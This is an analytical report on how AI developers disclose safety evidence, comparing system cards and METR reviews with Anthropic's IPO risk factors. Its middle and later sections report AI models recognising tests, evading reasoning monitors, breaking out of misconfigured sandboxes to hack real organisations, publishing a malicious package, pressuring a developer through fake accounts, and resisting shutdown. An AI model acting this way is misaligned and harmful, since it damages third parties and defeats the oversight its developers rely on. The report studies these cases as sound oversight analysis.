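Several projects compare documents across developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the policies that developers promise to follow. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) reads a small set of release documents closely, without scoring them.

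| Study | Sample | Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index | 13 developers | Points out of 100 | Average of 40, down from 58 in 2024; scores from 14 to 95 |
| Agent index | 30 agents | Number of eight safety topics with public information | Claude Code had all eight; Moonshot AI and Manus had one each |
| Framework study | 12 frameworks | 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance | No framework earned half of the available points |
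| Samadi | Eight documents from four developers | None | The better documents let an outsider follow the reasoning from test to release decision |

The fall in the transparency index is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition added new measures and scored several companies for the first time. One of those companies, xAI, tied for the lowest score.

Only four of the 30 agents in the agent index had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For most of the others, developers published no safety evaluations, and the evaluations that did exist mostly tested the underlying model. Someone who buys an agent that can use the customer's email and files may therefore find test results only for the model without those tools.

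A high disclosure score does not mean a product is safe. Claude Code, the only agent with information on all eight topics, was also one of eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. That may partly reflect how closely people watch it.

These scores share a weakness with the specificity measure for risk factors, which counts names and figures whether or not they matter. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for organizing published test results, acknowledges that its completeness score measures documentation, not the rigor of the test. It warns of "safetywashing", in which developers could present a high score as proof of good evaluation. It also does not determine whether any result is good enough for a model to be released, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction.

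### What a reader needs to interpret a test

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests. A reader would need to know how many requests there were, how hard the testers tried to get around the refusals, and whether they tested the version that customers will use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which calls for rigorous outside assessment of AI companies, cites two efforts to standardize how such details are reported. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. *Audit Cards*, by Staufer and colleagues, concerns the context of an evaluation, such as who the testers were and what access they had. Staufer and colleagues found that most existing reports left out important contextual details, including conflicts of interest.

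Samadi's examples show how much presentation matters. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium because the model scored medium in one category, persuasion, and lower in the others. Readers may remember that label and forget the method behind it. OpenAI was more careful in the card for its o1 model, where it cautioned that its tests gave only a lower bound on the risk, because better prompting or longer runs might reveal more ability. It also cautioned that the final product might perform differently from the tested version.

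Meta's report on its Muse Spark model separates the risk before safeguards from the risk after them. The model probably reached a high-risk category in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable. Readers can therefore see that the conclusion depends on the safeguards and focus their questions there. Google split its case for Gemini 3 Pro among a model card, a safety-framework report and a supplement on methods. The short model card states that the model reached none of Google's critical capability levels, but Google defines those levels only in a separate report.

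Samadi concludes that developers need to show more clearly how their evidence supports their claims, and that this matters more than writing longer reports. The SEC's experience with risk factors somewhat supports this view. But only one reader judged which documents were clearer, and Samadi did not test whether other readers understood those documents better.

None of these studies measures how much wording a card shares with other cards or with its previous version, as researchers have done for company reports, so they can't show how much of a typical card is boilerplate. Some repetition is easy to find and useful. For example, METR (2026) describes much the same working terms in its summary for the Claude Mythos 5.1 card as in its summary for the next version. A reader who knows the standard note would quickly notice if the terms changed.

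### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

The best-documented test of an AI compliance report concerns the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

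Anthropic supported the new rating with eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive, meaning that it affects the model in all situations, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in some situations is low.
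5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the kind that appears only in some situations.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered the right threats.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

Anthropic gives four reasons for the third claim: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behavior. It says each reason makes misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Moderate evidence can add up like this, but only if the pieces don't share a flaw. If Anthropic's tests miss a certain kind of misalignment, they would have missed it in the earlier models too, and the clean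 record of those models would add little evidence.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the section's argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all its conclusions.

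METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Of the eight claims, METR relied mostly on the first. This makes the agreement less reassuring than it sounds, because developers are trying to make models more capable, and a future model could undermine METR's main reason without being any worse aligned.

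METR's reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Failing to find a higher risk is good evidence against one only if the methods used would have revealed it, and the reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's would.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After seeing them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would have been too reassured about the monitoring. Anthropic may have had a good reason for leaving the examples out, since describing what monitoring missed could help somebody evade it.

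The evaluator's independence is also in dispute. SE Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has about 35 employees and accepts free use of AI companies' models, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. These ties might explain why METR accepted the "low" rating, but they do not easily explain why it published such severe criticism. Anthropic also could have stopped the review but allowed its publication.

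### Right conclusions, weak evidence

METR had found a similar mismatch in May. Anthropic argued in its February report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development (R&D), based partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before it could do all of the work.

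METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. Although Anthropic could not have included this later evidence, it could have run a better survey.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August version of the same argument. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic believed they had not.

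| Review | METR on the level of risk | METR on Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated R&D | Agreed that it was very low, using outside evidence | The report's evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | Best guess was that it was low, mainly because of limited capabilities | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026, automated R&D | Agreed that it was low | The models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold |

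Some reviews were more favorable. In March, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages cut from the public version, and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. The previous October, METR had read drafts of an earlier report with and without redactions and agreed that the risk was low (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

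These reviews all concern one developer, so they provide little evidence about how reliable other companies' reports are. A developer that never invited such scrutiny would have fewer criticisms on record, but its evidence might be weaker. Anthropic's main conclusions have held up fairly well under review, but its reports have been a poor guide to how confident readers should be in those conclusions.

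### When a model may recognize the test

An AI model might behave better because somebody is testing it, whereas a battery supplier does not become more reliable when a customer's lawyer writes a risk factor about it. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness", and Anthropic included it among the limitations it listed in August.

The problem affects some of the most impressive figures in recent system cards. Anthropic ran its models in a sandbox, a closed environment for AI agents, that it had deliberately weakened, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. The rate was 39% for Claude Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in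 the newer model's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic acknowledges makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

In separate tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

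A simple formula shows why the suspicion matters:

observed rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the share of tests in which the model suspects it is being tested, a is how often it misbehaves in those tests, and b is how often it misbehaves in the rest. If suspicion makes no difference, a and b are equal, and 3.1% is a fair estimate of how often the model would misbehave in similar real situations. But if the model suspects a test 96% of the time and never misbehaves when it does, all the misbehavior comes from the other 4% of tests, and b is 3.1% ÷ 4%, or about 78%.

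The 78% is an extreme case, not an estimate. It combines figures from two different sets of tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is. The model may also be just as suspicious during ordinary work, in which case its suspicion would not help it distinguish tests from real use. Still, readers cannot tell from the published 3.1% alone where in that range the true rate lies. Thousands more tests of the same kind would make that figure more precise but would not narrow the range.

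A developer could report the rate separately for runs in which the model writes that it may be in a test and runs in which it does not. That would help, although a model might suspect a test without writing anything about it. Developers could also make tests more realistic, but this carries risks, as AISI learned in 2026 after deliberately giving Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs (21%). In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

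Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. These explanations have opposite implications for a customer, but either could produce the same figure in a system card.

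The problem extends beyond Anthropic. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Disclosures like these are informative because they give readers reason to put less weight on the figures around them.

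### Who reads the documents

Samadi lists the readers a system card has to serve, including users, policymakers, safety researchers, journalists and business customers, but does not measure how many of them read it. The evidence on use is mostly individual examples.

Researchers at competing developers are one audience for system cards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) reports often talking to AI company researchers who follow other companies' system cards and risk reports to learn how they handle practical problems such as monitoring. Publication is the main way to share these details because sharing them privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. But Cotra, who works in outside evaluation, finds that the documents usually lack the detail that would make them really useful, and considers companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove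 cleanly.

Outside evaluators use the cards as evidence. In its March review, METR drew on the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, its own tests and outside research. Evaluators' reviews can also change what a developer knows or publishes. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report after the May review. In an earlier review, METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about how its training might make models' reasoning harder to monitor.

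Journalists read the documents quickly and sometimes misread them. SiliconANGLE covered the 186-page August report on the day it appeared and correctly reported that the misalignment rating had gone up. But it described misalignment as a category of "smaller hazards", when Anthropic had analyzed it as a possible cause of catastrophe.

Patient readers can learn a good deal from the changes between reports, much as investors can from changes in risk factors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for people in cybersecurity, compares that report with February's. According to the post, Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests, and had worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Lawyers would rarely volunteer such a specific lapse in boilerplate. The post also says that Anthropic's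 best tests of automated R&D had become too easy to distinguish between strong models.

Another post from Mowshowitz's newsletter, also titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to further lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behavior and agents that had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. The post criticizes Anthropic for conceding objections like these without changing its conclusions. It is reasonable to watch for this, because a developer could list every weakness in its argument and still leave readers unsure whether any mattered.

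Some disclosures apparently did not change what people did. Anthropic attributes the summer's incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards. Yet AISI still provided internet access as standard in its hacking tests when Mythos 5 misused it, and ended the practice only later. AISI's staff may have read the cards and underestimated the danger, or the cards may have been too general to show what this model would do with a live connection.

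California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the most visible decision that cites developers' safety disclosures, though its main cause was the attack on Hugging Face. None of the studies and reviews described here traces a customer's purchase, a new regulation or a refusal to use a model to a particular passage in a system card. Customers may well make such decisions without announcing them.

### Why developers leave things out

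The reason developers give most plainly for withholding information is competition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

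That reason is plausible because a description of how AI speeds up research is close to instructions for doing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered misalignment risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, except where noted, redactions had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

The competitors who might misuse the details include the researchers Cotra describes, who want to copy one another's safety methods. Developers could in principle publish how they monitor their agents and withhold how they train them, but the two can be hard to separate in practice. METR found that some of the evidence redacted from its November assessment was difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

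Developers also have reasons other than secrecy to be brief. Meta wanted people outside engineering to understand its early system cards, and found that simpler language could lose technical precision. Google's short model card for Gemini 3 Pro is easier to read than the framework report that supports it. Publishing exact test scenarios could also make the tests less reliable if later models learned to recognize them from their training data.

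A redaction does less damage when readers know what is missing. METR's November assessment included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, and it had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. Readers can then see which conclusions depend on evidence they can't check.

Giving evaluators more access does not necessarily give the public more information. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that under terms Anthropic announced on October 15, six METR staff members would get nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Under the older terms, Anthropic could have blocked METR's review of the misalignment section, but it redacted nothing. In November, the evaluators knew much more but had to leave out most of their best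 evidence.

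## How do Anthropic's warnings to investors compare with its safety documents?

Anthropic filed for an initial public offering on October 26, 2026, so it now describes the same AI models to investors and to people concerned with safety. On most topics that both sets of documents cover, the safety documents are more specific and give more numbers. But Anthropic also states some past failures as fact to investors, and it warned them that AI might soon dramatically speed up its research.

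### Ninety-three pages of risk factors

The risk factors in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) start on page 26. They fill 93 pages, nearly seven times the recent average for annual reports at the largest US companies, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They run to about 69,800 words, according to Mills's Axios article *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). Meta's IPO filing had 15,600 words of risk factors, and that of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, had 50,400.

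Much of the section covers ordinary business risks, some in useful detail. Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. It admits it has underestimated its computing needs before, and warns that it could overestimate them and pay for idle equipment.

The warnings about AI itself are much more unusual. When other large companies began adding AI to their risk factors, they most often warned that hackers might use it. Anthropic warns about hackers too. According to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), it also warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. The Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) highlights the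 warning that models might develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place.

An extreme warning can still be generic. Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included mock risk factors, including "no guarantee that the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization". Any leading AI developer could use that sentence or Anthropic's real warning about humanity, so neither would help an investor choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. But a rival could not copy Anthropic's account of how its own models broke into other organizations' computers.

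The table compares the passages on AI that drew the most attention from the press with Anthropic's safety documents on the same topics.

| Topic | To investors | In the safety documents | More specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during cybersecurity tests | Fact, with the number of models and an example | Fact, with models named, runs counted and causes examined | Safety documents |
| Models acting outside intended limits | Mostly a possibility | Observed behavior, sometimes with rates | Safety documents |
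| Reliability of alignment tests | May decline | General limits worded as possibilities, but one failure stated as fact | Safety documents |
| Overall level of risk | How bad the harm could be | How likely Anthropic thinks it is, in words | Depends on the question |
| AI speeding up AI research | A threshold that Anthropic may "imminently" meet | Threshold not met as of August | Safety documents on speed, the prospectus on timing |

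### Break-ins during tests

The break-ins offer the best comparison of the two kinds of document, because both describe them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports a search of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the real systems of three organizations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they hack into a simulated network to find hidden information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured.

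In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site that programmers use to share code. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's passwords to get further into its systems. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as real and kept attacking.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It reported in a longer assessment of the incidents that a much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

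Anthropic gave investors a shorter account than the one in its safety documents. According to Mills, it disclosed in the prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the example it gave, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information.

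Writing only that its models "could" gain access to outside systems would have been legally risky for Anthropic. The company is based in San Francisco, in the Ninth Circuit, where shareholders successfully challenged Facebook and Funko for presenting problems as hypothetical after they had occurred. The statutory safe harbor would not have helped, since it excludes initial public offerings. Anthropic had also already published the incidents. A cautious lawyer would therefore have recommended the same frank wording, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic was mainly trying to inform investors or to protect itself.

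In July, Anthropic considered the break-ins "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was mostly to blame. It partly withdrew this view in the longer assessment, which found two kinds of misalignment. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

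Anthropic ended the assessment with the reassurance that it had found no evidence that the models coordinated with one another, had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. Mills's account of the prospectus includes a similar reassurance, without the part about coordination, but does not mention either kind of misalignment. Investors who read only the facts and the reassurance would come away with a view closer to Anthropic's in July than to its later one.

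The July report was also a very detailed safety document. Its figures held up reasonably well, but its explanation did not. A reader who trusted the explanation because the figures were so exact would have been mistaken.

### Models acting outside their limits

Anthropic tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. In the filing, as quoted by Nolan, Anthropic says that misbehaving models could damage that work, add vulnerabilities to its systems or to the training of later models, or operate outside the company's controls. This risk factor is good in one respect, because it explains how the danger arises from the way Anthropic works. But it describes the danger as something that might happen and doesn't indicate how often.

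The safety documents describe what models have already done. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported "a willingness to perform misaligned actions" to complete difficult tasks. It had also, in rare cases, seen earlier versions of the model actively hide what they were doing. After the break-ins, it built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by attacking something out of bounds. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing to do so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply outside simulation.

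According to Mills, the prospectus discloses that AI models, including Anthropic's own, have acted in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. Because the statement groups Anthropic's models with other companies' models, an investor can't tell from it whether Claude is better or worse than its competitors.

A hand count on a few short passages illustrates the difference. It uses the specificity formula from the research on risk factors, labeled items divided by non-filler words. The first fragment is from the prospectus, as quoted by Nolan:

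> result in models operating outside of our intended controls

The second comes from Anthropic's assessment of the incidents, where "CTF" means capture-the-flag:

> commit a severely harmful action in the CTF replication roughly 80% of the time

The third is the July report's sentence about the package on PyPI:

> During that window, the package was downloaded and run on 15 real systems.

| Fragment | Labeled items | Non-filler words | Specificity |
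|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Incident assessment | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| July report | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The second fragment scores about twice the average of 0.054 for a risk-factor section, but so would almost any short fragment containing a percentage. The third is at least as concrete as the second but scores the same as the prospectus, because the formula counts percentages and sums of money but not plain numbers such as 15. Software might also mistake "Claude" for a person and raise Anthropic's score every time the company mentions its product. Anyone scoring whole documents this way would have to adapt the measure first.

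### Whether the tests can still be trusted

Anthropic warns investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. In a passage Nolan quotes, it adds that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Investors learn about an important problem, but not which measurements are affected or how badly.

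Anthropic often uses similarly cautious language in its safety documents. In the limitations section of its August risk report, it concedes that models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes and might recognize tests more often. Unlike the warnings to investors, these caveats follow about fifty pages of argument, so a reader can work out which conclusions would fail if one of them were true. For instance, if models are better at acting covertly than Anthropic thinks, then the first of its eight claims about misalignment is wrong, and METR relied on that claim most. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, also has separate sections on whether the model can keep secrets and whether training might have contaminated the tests.

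In its assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic goes further and says that a test had already failed. Its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic then tried new monitors on the old transcripts. Those that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught this kind of behavior reliably.

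A shareholder in the Ninth Circuit could argue that the warning to investors was already out of date, because "may decline" implied that the measurements still worked when Anthropic knew that they had missed something serious. Anthropic could reasonably answer that a test that fails once may never have been good enough, which is different from getting worse. The company also disclosed the break-ins elsewhere in the same section. But the example shows that a warning can be true and still omit the fact readers need to judge how seriously to take it.

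### The overall level of risk

In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low". The passages quoted from the prospectus contain no such rating, but describe how bad the harm could be. Anthropic warns that the losses from an AI catastrophe might be too large for any single insurer, and potentially for "the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover.

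The two documents can consistently call a risk "low" and existential, because the first word describes its likelihood and the second its severity. They also cover different periods. The August rating applies to particular models at a particular time, whereas the prospectus is for people who might own the shares for decades, during which the models will change a great deal.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. His estimate covers all AI, not only Anthropic's. If a "low" risk rating meant, to pick a hypothetical figure, a 0.5% chance of catastrophe in any one year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 20 years would be 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, even if the models never became more dangerous. A reassuring rating for today's models and an alarming long-term estimate can therefore both be sincere.

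An investor would need to know both the severity, which matters for insurance and lawsuits, and the likelihood, which matters for deciding how much to pay for the shares.

### A warning that changed within a week

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, mainly updated the company's accounts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amendment also added a warning about AI research. In it, Anthropic said its internal estimates and its expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting that definition could trigger extra safety rules.

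In August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, though with less confidence than before, and said its models did not meet its threshold for additional safeguards. According to an article carried by Webull, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

The August report therefore gives a better idea of how much AI was helping, but the November warning was more current and probably more useful to anyone who wanted to know what would happen next. That gave people interested in AI safety a good reason to read the prospectus. Investors could have spotted the warning by comparing the two versions. Risk factors seem to work best when read this way, since the research on annual reports found that new warnings contained most of the news.

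The word "may" also protects Anthropic if the threshold turns out to be far off, and "imminently" protects it if the company crosses the threshold soon after filing. The wording would protect Anthropic less well if the company had already met the definition when it filed. In its separate review of the August report's section on automated research, METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, although Anthropic believed they had not.

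The same passage is partly good news for shareholders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and interprets the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Unlike a battery supplier's failure, which is only bad for a bicycle company, faster AI research could make Anthropic's shares more valuable and its models more dangerous at the same time. An investor might care much more about the value of the shares.

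### Candid or evasive?

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning" about building a business on technology that may become harder to control. That seems right compared with other IPOs, since few companies tell investors that their product has broken into other people's computers, or that improving it could conflict with keeping it safe.

Mowshowitz reads the same document almost the opposite way. He objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment problems as fairly ordinary, and downplays both the danger and how much it would sacrifice for safety. He thinks the company wants to claim an important mission while sounding as normal as possible.

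Nolan's complaint about the passive voice is overstated if he means it literally, because some of the sentences he quotes are active. One is a warning that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". But the responsible party in these sentences is "AI" or "systems" rather than Anthropic, which may be what bothers him.

Mowshowitz's criticism is more persuasive because he doesn't criticize everything Anthropic publishes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he was moderately positive about the August document. He found almost all of its 186 pages meaningfully new, and had not expected Anthropic to disclose so many of its mistakes. Two months later he described filings like the prospectus as mostly repetitive boilerplate, though with parts that matter. He is only one reader, and he already believed that advanced AI was extremely dangerous. But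 he applied the same standards to both documents, so he can judge the difference between them better than someone who has read only the prospectus.

Mills and Mowshowitz disagree less than they appear to. Mills compares Anthropic's filing with those of other companies going public, while Mowshowitz compares it with the danger as he sees it and with what Anthropic has said elsewhere. A filing can be franker than other prospectuses and still be less frank than the company's own risk report.

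### Risks to everyone else

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, objects that the prospectus includes a harm to the public only if it might become a cost to Anthropic. Chakravorti found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and none of workers losing skills because they use it.

This is mostly how risk factors are supposed to work, since Item 105 requires companies to disclose what makes an investment risky. If a doctor slowly loses the ability to spot tumors, Anthropic's shareholders aren't at risk unless patients sue, customers leave or regulators step in. Anthropic does sometimes go beyond direct costs, as when it warns that AI could concentrate wealth and power.

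Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover harms to other people. It would also state who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. The proposal draws on a register of 103 AI risks that Chakravorti compiled with Oxfam. Its examples include a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people and Kenyan workers who labeled disturbing content. These harms are serious, but Chakravorti does not link either to Anthropic's products, so they are better evidence that AI can hurt bystanders than that Anthropic left something out.

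Anthropic already publishes several documents, but none quite serves as a public risk statement. Its August risk report focuses on catastrophes, so it would not normally cover a gradual loss of skills. The company is also a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, promises "an honest accounting" and gives many figures, including more than 33,000 serious security flaws that Claude helped people find and a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases that its dashboards flagged in Burkina Faso. These figures measure benefits, and a public risk statement would need similar figures for harms.

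Anthropic has a legal reason to be careful with such numbers. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic lists its openness as a risk factor, warning investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". California's suit against OpenAI cites OpenAI's own safety reports, which suggests the worry is realistic.

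## Which findings about risk factors carry over to AI safety documents?

Of six main findings about risk factors, two carry over to AI safety documents, three do in part, and one does not. The biggest obstacle is that companies write risk factors to warn investors, whereas much of a system card reassures people about a model the developer has decided to release.

| Finding about risk factors | Condition behind it | Verdict for AI documents |
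|---|---|---|
| Generic text can still inform on average | Many companies to compare, and a share price that reflects what the best readers learn | In part |
| Changes tell more than levels | Companies cover the same subjects every year and keep most of the old text | Carries over, especially to periodic risk reports |
| Specific wording informs more | Companies can omit details, but outsiders can often catch false ones | In part |
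| Reviewers can reward boilerplate | Judges and SEC staff decide what is adequate, and companies copy what they accept | In part, since few reviewers have ruled yet |
| A mandate narrows differences between companies | Some companies had little reason to disclose before | Carries over for the topics covered, less so for quality |
| Format rules do not shorten text | Companies keep their legal reasons for writing long sections | Does not carry over |

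### What readers can learn

Risk-factor sections could be mostly boilerplate and still inform investors, because a few traders who read them carefully were enough to move the stock price. Other investors got some of the benefit without reading anything. A hospital choosing an AI model has no such price to rely on. If an evaluator finds a serious weakness on page 140 of a system card, a hospital that hasn't read the card learns of it only if someone passes it on.

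Legislators who have never opened a system card can learn about its findings from a witness, but they depend on the witness to choose the right passage. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, the policy director of the nonprofit Secure AI testified about developers' own safety evaluations while Illinois legislators were considering an AI safety bill. Three leading companies had reported that their models could provide meaningful help in building a biological weapon.

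New risk factors told investors more than old ones because most of the text stayed the same. Anthropic's periodic risk reports are also fairly consistent from one to the next, and the change in the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" was easy to spot. System cards are less consistent because the model and the tests often change together. If an old model deleted protected files in 6% of runs on one test and its successor does so in 2% of runs on a new test, the successor may be safer or the new test may be easier. The developer can find out by running the old model on the new test. If the old model also deletes protected files in 2% of runs, the drop came from the change of test.

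A lack of change is harder to interpret. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (*Whose Risks Count?*, 2026) matched 9,001 recorded AI incidents with 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. For 1,901 of the incidents, they could compare filings from before and after. They used language models to sort incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, and checked samples of the results against a person's judgment.

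In 845 cases, the company warned of the relevant type of risk both before and after the incident. Companies left the passage unchanged in 45% of these cases and revised it without adding anything about that risk in another 44%. Only 23 incidents led to a revision that mentioned the particular technology, product or harm. An unchanged warning is therefore weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, and the same could be true of an unchanged caveat in a system card.

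Specific wording helped investors partly because a company that publishes false details risks being caught. If an electric bicycle company names the wrong battery supplier, the real supplier, a competitor or a journalist may notice. Outsiders usually can't check an AI developer's claim that a model misbehaved in 3.1% of tests, and even an accurate figure can mislead if the model recognized that it was being tested. Specific figures in a system card deserve more trust when an outside evaluator has seen the records behind them.

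Details can also help attackers, a problem that *Frontier AI Auditing* calls the "transparency-security trade-off". A developer may therefore have a good reason to be vague where readers most need details.

### What reviewers and rules can do

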